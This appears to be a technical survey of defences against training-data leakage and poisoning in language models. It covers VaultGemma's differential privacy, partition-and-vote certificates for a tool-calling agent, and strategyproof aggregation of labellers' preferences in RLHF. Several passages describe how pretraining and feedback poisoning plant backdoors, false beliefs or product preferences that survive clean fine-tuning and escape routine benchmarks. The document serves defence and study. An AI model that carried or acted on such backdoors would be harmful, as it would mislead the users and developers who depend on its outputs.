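| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
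|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

Google says private training now produces models comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

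VaultGemma lost the most on TriviaQA, where it got less than a third of Gemma 3's score. On SIQA it was only three points behind. Many sequences contain some evidence about how people behave, while a piece of trivia may occur in only a few, so the cap would probably harm trivia most.

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) gives a theoretical reason for this kind of loss. Feldman observes that real data often has a long tail, meaning that a large share of cases belong to kinds that are individually very rare. Suppose a task includes 200,000 such kinds, each making up one case in a million, so that together they account for 20% of cases. A training set of a million examples will contain about 74,000 of these kinds exactly once.

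A learner cannot distinguish a lone example that is a mistake from one that is the only example of a kind that will appear again. If it ignores all of these lone examples, it has no examples of the 74,000 kinds they represent, which make up about 7.4% of future cases. To do better on those cases, it must let one example determine its answer for a whole kind. More data would help with these kinds, but a long tail also contains rarer ones.

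Feldman measures memorisation by how much training on an example changes the model's chance of giving that example's correct label. Differential privacy limits this change. If there are 1,000 possible labels and a model that never saw the example would guess correctly 0.1% of the time, then at ε = 2 a model that did see it can be right at most 0.74% of the time. A learner with that guarantee must do badly on kinds of example it has seen only once, regardless of its design.

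The limit applies whether a source is right or wrong. If one web page contains a correct warning that a medicine is dangerous, VaultGemma can learn this only if enough other training sequences contain the same information.

### Repeated text

The guarantee protects a source less if its text appears several times in the training data, because each copy counts as a separate unit. Google sampled documents from many collections and drew more heavily on the better ones, so a document could appear up to seven times, although for most collections it was fewer than three. For a short document with seven copies, the combined ε is 14 and the factor is about 1.2 million. A longer document has several sequences per copy and even less protection.

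Che and colleagues calculated exactly how far k copies can change the probability of an outcome when δ is zero. For an even number of copies, the limit is

1 − e^(−kε/2)

and the formula for odd numbers is similar. At ε = 2, the limit rises from 76 percentage points for one copy to 86 for two and 97 for three. For seven copies it is 99.9, so the guarantee no longer rules out much.

The harder a secret is to guess, the more training sequences it can appear in and still be protected. Che and colleagues also prove that the chance of extracting a secret from a model is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the model, plus δ. Someone with one guess at a random ten-digit number has a one in ten billion chance of being right. If that number appears in nine of VaultGemma's training sequences, the guarantee still keeps the chance of extracting it below 1%, but it no longer ensures this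 if the number appears in ten.

To test for memorisation, Google drew about a million samples from the training data, gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. A match counted as exact if every token agreed and as approximate if the texts differed by no more than 10%. VaultGemma produced no matches of either kind, while every earlier Gemma model in the comparison produced some.

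In a 2026 audit, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi reached a different result by testing different texts. They argue that a uniform sample consists mostly of passages that occur only once, which language models rarely memorise. They instead used about 15,000 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and whose first 50 tokens always have the same continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which has a similar training recipe but no differential privacy, completed 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B completed 10.7%.

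When the auditors allowed five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%. Differential privacy thus appears to have reduced memorisation of frequent text by about 30%, although Gemma 2 2B's larger size may explain part of the difference.

The two tests are compatible, because the guarantee protects single sequences and the auditors deliberately looked for repeated text. In one case, they supplied the first half of a long code that looks random, and VaultGemma produced the second half. The guarantee makes this almost impossible for a code that appeared in only one training sequence, so the code had very probably appeared in several.

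Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for people's contact details, and two answers matched real people. They do not treat this as proof of memorisation, because they had no access to VaultGemma's training data. The lack of access also limits their main result. They knew how often each passage occurred in the Pile, but not how many of VaultGemma's training sequences contained it, so they could not establish how many copies of a text it takes for the model to begin repeating it.

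## Splitting a tool-calling agent's training data and taking a vote

VaultGemma's guarantee is useful against only a few poisoned sequences. A developer can get a guarantee that covers hundreds of poisoned examples by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each part and having the models vote, so that each example affects only one model. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied this approach to an agent that chooses which software tool to call, using 500 models trained on 100 examples each.

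### One example, one vote

The approach is called Deep Partition Aggregation, and Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, designed it for image classifiers. It has three steps:

1. A hash function, which turns any piece of data into a number by a fixed rule, assigns each training example to one of S *shards*. No example belongs to more than one shard.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard.
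3. When a request arrives, every model gives an answer, and the answer with the most votes wins.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to shards in rotation, inserting one at the front would push every later example into a different shard and could change all S models. Training must also be reproducible, or a model's vote might change even when its data hasn't. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each shard and fix the random numbers that training uses.

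The certificate follows from counting votes. Suppose the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b. Adding or removing one example alters one shard, so at most one model changes its vote. The worst case is a vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After k changes, the lead is at least

(a − k) − (b + k) = a − b − 2k

If a − b is at least 2k + 1, the winner still leads by at least 1 vote. Every other rival started with b votes or fewer, so none can overtake it either. The proof holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, because it assumes that one bad example gives the attacker complete control of that shard's model.

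Suppose 20 models vote 15 to 5. At worst, four changes reduce this to 11 to 9, so the certificate covers four changes, which is called the *certified radius*. A fifth could produce a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of answers, so the winner still wins after a fifth change if it comes first in that order. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different shards, so a radius of four covers only two replacements. Even a unanimous vote has a radius of at most half the number of shards.

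The developer does not need a clean copy of the data to use the certificate. If the models have already trained on up to four poisoned examples and vote 15 to 5, the same proof shows that removing the poison would not change the answer, even when the request contains a backdoor trigger. However, the certificate compares training sets on the same request, so it cannot rule out a trigger that would also fool a model trained on clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) states this as an assumption of the method.

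Levine and Feizi's own results are now mainly of historical interest. With MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, split into 1,200 shards, the vote classified 95.9% of test images correctly. For half the test images, the answer was correct and had a certificate covering 448 insertions or removals. CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs, was much harder. With 50 shards, accuracy was 70.2%, and the corresponding certificate covered nine insertions or removals.

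### Why generated text breaks the simple certificate

A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, so a certificate for the fifth token assumes that the first four stay the same. If an attacker can change the second token, the models vote on the fifth in a different context, and the original vote count no longer applies.

Voting on whole responses would avoid this problem, but differently worded responses with the same meaning could split the vote. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the winning response may have little or no lead to certify.

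Ghitu and Wicker's main solution is to hold a vote on every token. All the models add the winning token to the response and then vote on the next. Suppose the votes on three tokens have radii of 4, 7 and 1. A single change cannot alter the first token, so the second vote has the same context, and the third does too for the same reason. The radius for the whole sequence is therefore the smallest of the three, 1. The models can also vote on phrases of about 5 to 20 tokens, which is faster but may split the vote.

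This certificate is often stricter than users need, since even a harmless change of wording counts as a failure. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish two properties. A response is *stable* if k changes to the training data cannot alter any of its tokens. It is *valid* if k changes cannot produce a particular harmful output, which someone must specify in advance.

Targeted Partition Aggregation, an algorithm for certifying validity, finds the smallest number of votes an attacker would have to move to make the harmful output win. The attack that moves the fewest votes always takes each one from whichever other answer is currently leading and gives it to the harmful output. For example, if 20 models choose between searching the web, searching the user's files and sending an email, and sending an email would be harmful, the attacker would move each vote to sending an email from whichever search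 currently has more votes.

| Votes moved | Search the web | Search files | Send an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The stability radius is zero because moving one vote from the web search to the file search would tie them. But the attacker needs five changes to tie the email with the leading search and six to make it win outright, so the email is ruled out for up to four changes.

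Validity suits tool calls better than prose because an agent has a finite list of tools, and a developer can treat every wrong one as harmful. Dangerous advice can be worded in countless ways, and a certificate against one wording does not cover the others.

### The tool-calling experiment

Ghitu and Wicker took their training examples from Toucan, a public dataset of synthetic tool use. They kept the 150 most common tools, which left 50,000 examples, and divided these into 500 shards of 100. On each shard, they fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with 1 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In a version that needed less compute, they adapted only the last three of the model's 16 layers. To calculate the radius for each request, they treated every valid tool call other than the chosen one as harmful.

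| | No fine-tuning | 500 models, all layers | 500 models, last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool chosen | 40% | 67% | 54% |
| Median certified radius | none | 249 | 163 |
| Time per answer on one GPU | 0.3 seconds | 150 seconds | about 25 seconds |

With all layers adapted, an attacker would have to add or remove about 249 training examples, or 0.5% of the dataset, to change the agent's choice of tool on the median request. Altering an existing example can count as both a removal and an addition, so the guarantee covers only about 124 alterations.

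The largest possible radius was 250, so on at least half the requests almost all of the 500 models must have chosen the same tool. The vote still chose the wrong tool a third of the time. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a prediction can be stable without being correct. Levine and Feizi counted only correct answers towards their median, but Ghitu and Wicker report radii and accuracy separately, so some of their large radii may belong to wrong choices.

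The experiment also leaves out a comparison with one model trained on all 50,000 examples, which would show how much the split reduces accuracy. One reason to expect a reduction is that a shard of 100 examples cannot cover all 150 tools if each example demonstrates only one. Every model would then lack examples of at least 50 tools, and for those it would have to rely on its pretraining and the contents of the request.

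A single correct example has as little effect on the vote as a single poisoned one. Suppose all 500 models vote for a tool that no longer works, and a developer adds an example showing the replacement. One model may change its vote, but the other 499 are trained on shards without the correction. The developer would have to add it to at least 251 shards to overturn the vote.

The 150 seconds come from running 500 models one after another. With enough hardware to run them all at once, an answer would take 0.3 seconds but use just as much computation. For image classifiers, Wang and Feizi partly solve this by making each model smaller, since it has less to learn. They divide the width of each model's layers by √S. Computation grows roughly with the square of the width, so S narrow models should need about as much computation as one wide model. With a dataset of 1.3 million images split into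 16 shards, training took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 for a single model, but prediction still took about six to eight times as long. A developer who starts from a pretrained language model cannot simply make it narrower, and would need a smaller pretrained model for the shards.

### Preference training with 20 shards

The vote gave weaker guarantees in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. Ghitu and Wicker divided Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless answers into 20 shards. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the certificate guaranteed that k changed examples could not alter the first token. The last column, on validity, gives the percentage for which nine changed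 examples could not make the model produce the first token of a chosen unsafe answer.

| Model | Stable, k = 1 | Stable, k = 5 | Stable, k = 9 | Stable with run-off, k = 9 | Valid, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6 | 70.2 | 45.5 | 62.0 | 54.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3 | 45.2 | 9.6 | 42.4 | 26.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8 | 67.4 | 22.5 | 53.9 | 38.6 |

Plain voting kept the first token fixed in only 10% to 46% of cases at k = 9, because nine changes require a lead of 19 and, with 20 voters, even a split of 19 to 1 gives a lead of only 18. Apart from ties, the certificate holds only when all 20 models begin their answer with the same token. A run-off election, in which the models vote again between the two leading tokens, gives larger guarantees because it also counts the votes of models that first backed a losing token.

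The guarantees also cover very little text. Plain voting certified an average of about six tokens from the start of the response at k = 1, and less than one at k = 9. For validity, the average certified length fell from 20–25 tokens at k = 1 to eight or nine at k = 9.

Some of the agreement may reflect how little the models learned. In a further test, Ghitu and Wicker found that later phrases had larger radii than earlier ones, because the models tended to settle into the same stock refusal. They suggest that small shards strengthen this effect. Such refusals are stable but do little to help someone with a reasonable request.

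Ghitu and Wicker also calculated what one set of poisoned examples could do to a batch of 100 prompts. By this measure, 93% to 99% of first tokens were protected at k = 9. The improvement matters if an attacker wants to corrupt many answers, but not if a single harmful response is enough.

In practice, the vote resisted more poisoning than its certificates guaranteed. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data so that models would bring up a chosen topic, such as Tesla, whenever the prompt ended with a trigger phrase. At that level, almost every shard would contain some poison, so the certificates guaranteed nothing. Yet voting reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons with a single model. Where the single model was most vulnerable, the rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%.

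One likely explanation is that each of the 20 models saw only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Each shard's model also trained for 250 steps, versus 5,000 for the single model, so shorter training may account for some of the protection.

### How small the shards can be

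More shards mean more votes but less data for each voter. When Levine and Feizi increased the number of shards on CIFAR-10 from 50 to 250, the median radius fell from nine to five. With 1,000 shards, the vote classified fewer than half of the images correctly.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a general limit behind this trade-off. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any method can learn to answer a given question reliably. If a training set has N examples, the conjecture holds that no defence can tolerate more than about

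c × N/n

poisoned examples, where c is a constant. Beyond that, an attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed can reduce the learner to guessing. The intuition is that a random sample of n examples from a training set with N/n poisoned ones will contain one poisoned example on average, so even the minimum needed for learning is unlikely to be clean.

Wang and colleagues support the conjecture with an argument about two possible worlds that call for different answers. Let δ be the total variation distance between the worlds, which is the largest difference in any one event's probability between them. They prove that a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart, and that an attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing δN of the N examples on average. If δ is 1%, the learner needs at least about 100 examples,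 and the attacker needs to change about 500 out of 50,000.

They prove the conjecture in full for three kinds of task:

- matching k groups of inputs to their k labels, when the learner can already tell which inputs belong together;
- memorising the labels of inputs that have nothing to do with one another;
- classifying points when each class forms a round cloud with a normal distribution.

The proofs exclude learners that ignore their data, such as one that always gives the same answer. They also do not cover language models, though the conjecture is still a plausible guide for them.

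Hanneke and colleagues prove a similar limit for any task with two labels, provided some rule in the set the learner considers is perfectly accurate. The limit depends on the set's VC dimension, d, a measure of complexity equal to the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. If an attacker who knows the test question can replace a share η of the training examples, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to d × η. The number of examples needed for learning also grows with d, so this limit has the same form as the conjecture.

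The limit is worse when no rule is perfect. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that the unavoidable extra error is then about √(d × η), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and one poisoned example in 10,000, d × η is 1%, but its square root is 10%. Achieving this requires a learner that makes some choices at random, because on some tasks an attacker can push any deterministic learner's error close to 100%. Levine and Feizi's vote is deterministic, so it may do badly when the right answer is inherently uncertain.

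All of these limits concern attacks on one chosen answer. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the Lethal Dose Conjecture overestimates how much attacks can lower overall accuracy, because the poison that changes one answer may not change another.

The conjecture implies that a developer should put about n examples in each shard. Models trained on smaller shards cannot learn the task, while larger shards leave fewer models to vote and bring no benefit. If the shards are the right size and the models learn as efficiently as possible, partitioning and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

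Learning from fewer examples therefore makes a stronger guarantee possible. Wang and colleagues trained their models on both original and altered images, which let each model reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 with half as much data. They could then use twice as many shards, which roughly doubled the certified radius. On a dataset of traffic signs, the radius more than tripled. Pretraining has a similar effect on a language model. OLMo-2-1B-Instruct could already choose the right tool 40% of the time, which is presumably why 100 examples per shard were enough to be useful.

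### A backdoor in the shared model

All 500 tool-calling models began as copies of the same pretrained model, and the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model had a backdoor, every copy would start with it. The models might then all vote for the attacker's choice of tool, and the certificate would show a radius near 250 for a harmful call.

Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove such a backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used the original OLMo code to train models of up to 7 billion parameters, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. After clean fine-tuning and preference training, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat private instructions, and the third gave it false beliefs or a preference for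 certain products without any trigger. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive.

The command-line agents that Hu and colleagues trained are closer to the tool-calling case. Their backdoor was barely detectable after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format. It appeared after the first stage of clean fine-tuning, and in the largest model the two later stages left it almost unchanged. Ordinary testing would probably have missed it, since the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean ones.

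A vote might still block some of these attacks. Hu and colleagues needed only one harmful command in 32 attempts, whereas an attacker facing a vote needs more models to choose the harmful command than any other answer in the same vote. Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor when the examples directly contradict it, but a shard of 100 ordinary examples may contain none that contradict it.

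A developer could build the shards on several independently pretrained models, so that no single pretrained model supplied a majority of the votes. This would help less if the models had learned from the same web pages, because the same poison could affect them all, as in the 250-document experiment.

### One contributor in many shards

The unit in these certificates is a training example, but one contributor may supply hundreds. Hashing by content scatters them across the shards. Someone who supplies m examples can expect to reach

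S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵐ)

of S shards. With 500 shards, 500 examples would reach about 316 of them. That contributor would have supplied only 1% of the tool-calling dataset but could affect a majority of the votes. About 350 examples would be enough to reach half the shards. Synthetic data makes this problem harder to see, because the model that generated the examples is itself a source and may be behind a large share of every shard.

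Splitting the data by contributor solves the problem if the developer knows who supplied what. In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this for federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a model together without sending their data to a central server. They point out that certificates for individual examples fail in this setting because one participant can poison any number of its own examples. One version of their method assigns participants to groups by hashing their user IDs, so each participant can change only one vote, however many examples it poisons.

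They tested this version on MNIST images divided among 1,000 participants in 500 groups. With 100 malicious participants, the vote was guaranteed to classify at least 81% of the test images correctly, whatever those participants did.

The method also limits large, honest contributors. An expert who supplies 5,000 correct examples still affects only one vote, and the models in the other groups learn nothing from those examples. The guarantee depends on the user IDs. A participant cannot change its ID after registering, but Cao and colleagues note that an attacker with a powerful computer could simulate many phones. One person could therefore control all 100 malicious participants in their test.

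## Limiting each labeller when a model learns from preferences

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pools all labellers' comparisons, whereas FLCert groups training data by contributor. Standard RLHF therefore doesn't limit what a single labeller can contribute.

RLHF starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt. Labellers choose the better answer in each pair, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers, a and b, have rewards r(a) and r(b), then

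P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The probability that an answer is chosen depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance, a difference of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%. The developer finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, then trains the language model to write answers with high rewards.

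### How pooling weights the labellers

A labeller's weight in pooled data grows with the number of comparisons they make. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study models that choose between two answers to each prompt. They prove that if the prompts in use resemble those in training, pooled RLHF has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a labeller at random for each prompt and copying their choice. Someone who supplied 4% of the labels would be picked 4% of the time.

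A single labeller can supply a sizeable share of the data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes an early Anthropic assistant, reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web, five of the 56 contractors provided about half. The dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) drew on 3,603 people, and the most prolific completed 249 conversations, almost ten times the median of 26.

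Labellers with strong preferences also gain weight, because they choose more consistently. Suppose two people each compare the same two kinds of answer 100 times. One slightly prefers formal answers, by a reward difference of 0.5, and chooses them about 62 times. The other prefers informal answers by a difference of 5 and chooses them 99 times. Informal answers win 137 of the 200 comparisons. The first labeller could cancel most of this advantage by pretending to have an equally strong preference.

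A labeller can also benefit from lying about the order of answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if every pair is equally likely to come up, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others. Suppose five people compare every pair among four answers, W, X, Y and Z. Three rank W first and X second, two rank X first and W second, and all five rank Y and Z below both. W wins 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 comparisons and X wins 2 + 5 + 5 = 12. If one of X's supporters falsely claims that W is worse than Y and Z, W drops to 11 and X comes first.

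The lie works because the system then favours the answer with the highest score. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled RLHF is strategyproof (nobody can gain by misreporting) when labellers are perfectly consistent and the model gives each answer in a pair as often as labellers chose it. A false label would then only make the model give the labeller's preferred answer less often. Labellers' incentive to lie therefore depends partly on how the developer uses the rewards.

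### What one user could teach a model

Some developers also train on upvotes and downvotes from ordinary users. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what a single user could achieve with these votes. In their simulation, the user could write prompts and rate the answers but could not edit the answers or the training data. The user wrote prompts that sometimes led the model to make a false claim, then upvoted the answers that contained it.

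The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the attacker. When asked to choose between the truth and the false claim that an invented animal existed, the trained model chose the false claim 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5% before training. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so routine testing would probably have missed the attack.

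Honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. As in the 250-document experiment, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, perhaps because ordinary feedback is about other subjects.

These figures come from multiple-choice questions with two options, which are an easy test for the attacker. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the invented facts and false news had no effect in datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary test, false answers appeared in 16% of responses when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, but one user would normally supply far fewer. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach and appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers after only 200 poisoned ratings. With direct preference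 optimisation instead of the main training method, the effect on multiple-choice questions was much weaker, at 11%. Hillel and colleagues used small open models, and commercial services may have safeguards that these lacked.

In the false news test, the effect became statistically significant at 100 poisoned ratings, so with a limit of 50 ratings per account, the user would have needed at least two accounts to submit that many.

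### How one labeller can mislead an average

Equalising the number of comparisons does not remove the incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider k labellers who each judge n pairs of answers chosen by the developer. A list of d numbers, φ, describes each answer's features, and labeller i has a list of weights, θᵢ, showing how much that person cares about each feature. The reward that labeller i gets from an answer is

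rᵢ = θᵢ · φ

which means multiplying each weight by the matching feature and adding up the results. The goal is the behaviour with the highest average reward across labellers. A dishonest labeller judges the pairs as if they had different weights.

Suppose the features are technical detail and warmth. One labeller cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and another only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). A balanced answer has features (½, ½), and a technical answer has (¾, 0). The balanced answer gives the two labellers a total reward of 1 and the technical answer gives ¾, so a method that averages rewards picks the balanced one. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth and reports (1, −1), the balanced answer's total falls to ½. The method then picks the technical answer, and the first labeller's true reward rises from ½ to ¾.

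The damage to everyone else can be far greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeller can make Pessimistic Social Welfare, a published method that maximises average reward with an allowance for uncertainty, perform almost arbitrarily badly. Here is a version of their example with ten labellers:

| | Accurate answer | Promotional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Features (accuracy, brand mention, bullet points) | (0.99, 0, 0) | (0, 0.01, 0.995) |
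| True total reward | 8.91 | 0.01 |
| Total reward after the lie | 8.91 | 8.955 |

Nine labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1. The tenth cares only about brand mentions, also with a weight of 1, but claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 9. The promotional answer wins, although it is almost worthless to everyone, including the tenth labeller.

A cap on the size of the weights would not necessarily prevent this. The lie in the example works even with a cap of 9, because the honest labellers' weights are only a ninth of the cap. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length would stop this particular lie, but it would also remove honest information about which labellers care most.

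### Why strategyproofness can cost a factor of k

The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, a central result in voting theory from the 1970s, applies to elections with at least three possible outcomes, which voters may rank in any order. In such elections, the only strategyproof rule that does not involve chance is a dictatorship, which always follows one fixed voter.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to RLHF by giving every answer its own feature, so that a labeller's weights can express any ranking. A strategyproof RLHF method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always follow the same labeller or only ever choose between the same two answers.

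Suppose there are ten labellers and the method always follows the first. That labeller values one answer at 1 and another at just under 1. The other nine value the second answer at 1 and the first at 0. The method picks the first answer, for a total reward of 1, when the second would have given almost 10. A method restricted to two fixed answers can do even worse, since everyone may find both nearly worthless.

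A lottery has the same problem. Suppose each of the ten labellers has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others. Picking a labeller at random and choosing their favourite gives a total value of about 1. There may be a compromise that all ten value at just under 1, for a total of almost 10, but the lottery never chooses it because it is nobody's favourite.

In general, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. More data does not raise this limit, because the proof still applies when the method knows everyone's reported weights exactly. But this is a worst-case limit, and real labellers may agree much more than the ones in these examples.

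### Taking a median over labellers' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the k-fold loss by also assuming that the model can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. The set of possible behaviours then forms a box with one dimension per feature. Since rewards are linear, each labeller wants every feature at its highest or lowest level. The problem becomes a series of choices between two options, to which the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply.

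The following table gives the weights of five labellers. Suppose that each feature can range from −1 to 1.

| Labeller | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | −0.5 | 1 |
| E | −2 | −1 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Median | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The median weight for detail is positive, so the model is as detailed as possible. Labeller E would like less detail and could report −4 instead of −2. That would move the mean from 0.2 to −0.2 and reverse a decision based on the mean, but the median would stay at 0.5. Labeller C, whose weight is the median, could change the decision, but only by reporting a negative weight, which would produce the result C does not want.

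If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, this rule would be fully strategyproof. In practice, the developer has to estimate them from a limited number of choices. The authors' method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, allows for errors in these estimates:

1. For each labeller, find the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), which is the set of weights that makes that person's choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model.
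2. Surround each estimate with a confidence set containing all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the choices.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeller's confidence set and take the median for every feature. Do this for all possible combinations to get a set of possible medians.
4. For every behaviour the model could adopt, calculate its average reward under the least favourable of these medians.
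5. Choose the behaviour for which this worst-case reward is highest.

For example, if the median weight for warmth could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6, full warmth could produce a reward as low as −0.2, and full coldness one as low as −0.6. The method would choose a neutral level, which guarantees a reward of zero.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the most that labeller i can gain by misreporting is

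c × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, k the number of labellers and n the number of comparisons each of them makes. The term κᵢ measures how poorly labeller i's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours. It is large if, for instance, the answers in those pairs rarely differ in warmth. The labeller cannot change κᵢ, because it depends only on which pairs the developer selects. The remaining term, c, does not depend on the number of comparisons, so collecting four times as many roughly halves the bound.

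The guarantee may still be weak at realistic sizes. With 15 features, 2,387 labellers, 67 comparisons each and δ = 5%, the square root is about 0.62. But c includes a factor of 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is a limit on the size of any reward. For R = 3, this factor is about 22, which could easily make the bound larger than any gain a labeller could achieve.

The labellers' only remaining incentive is to exaggerate preferences they really hold. Labeller C slightly favours detail, but might overstate this preference because a few unlucky choices could suggest the opposite. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such exaggeration does not weaken their guarantee on overall welfare.

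The assumption that features are independent is harder to satisfy. An answer cannot be both exhaustive and very short, so a model that writes text cannot set thoroughness and brevity separately. If features constrain one another, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Menus and lotteries

Wojtowicz and colleagues, who also assume that rewards are linear, prove more generally that a method is strategyproof exactly when it works like a menu. Other people's reports determine which outcomes are available to you, and the method gives you your favourite among them. Your own report cannot add to the menu, so you have no reason to lie.

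The median fits this description. Given the other four reports in the table, labeller C's menu for detail contains both the highest and the lowest level. Labeller B's menu for warmth contains only the lowest level, because the median stays negative whatever B reports.

One family of these methods holds a separate vote on each choice between two answers and counts only which answer each person prefers, since counting strength of preference would reward exaggeration. It includes *random dictatorship*, in which the system picks a person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and follows that person's preferences. If the system picks you, an honest report gives you what you want, and otherwise your report has no effect. Gibbard showed in 1977 that random dictatorship is the only reasonable strategyproof lottery when people can have any preferences. Linear rewards rule out many preferences,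 so other methods are possible. A single model that sometimes varies its answers can have the same average effect as a lottery, so the developer does not have to run one for each prompt.

Random dictatorship also limits influence directly, because changing one person's report alters the probability of any outcome by at most that person's chance of being picked. With 2,387 people and equal chances, that is about 0.04%. Under the median, by contrast, the model would move from one extreme to the other if labeller C switched sides on detail.

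Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the welfare loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit in the worst case, which arises when a small group strongly wants something that the majority mildly opposes. They did not find this pattern in real judgements about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. All these results depend on how well the chosen features capture what people care about.

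### Minorities with strong needs

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of such a minority. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from students, most of whom come from wealthy families. These wealthier students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, so the assistant learns to mention it less. They benefit slightly, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

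Suppose 80% of the students give this information a weight of −1 and the remaining 20% give it a weight of 10. The mean weight is 1.2, so including the information would raise total welfare. But the median is −1, so the assistant leaves it out. Random dictatorship would include it a fifth of the time if each student were equally likely to be chosen.

The example also shows a gap in the welfare guarantee for Pessimistic Median of MLEs. The guarantee's proof uses a lemma that the median approaches the mean as the number of labellers grows. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically around the mean, but in the example the two stay 2.2 apart however many students take part. The guarantee therefore does not cover the cases in which a median does the most harm to a minority.

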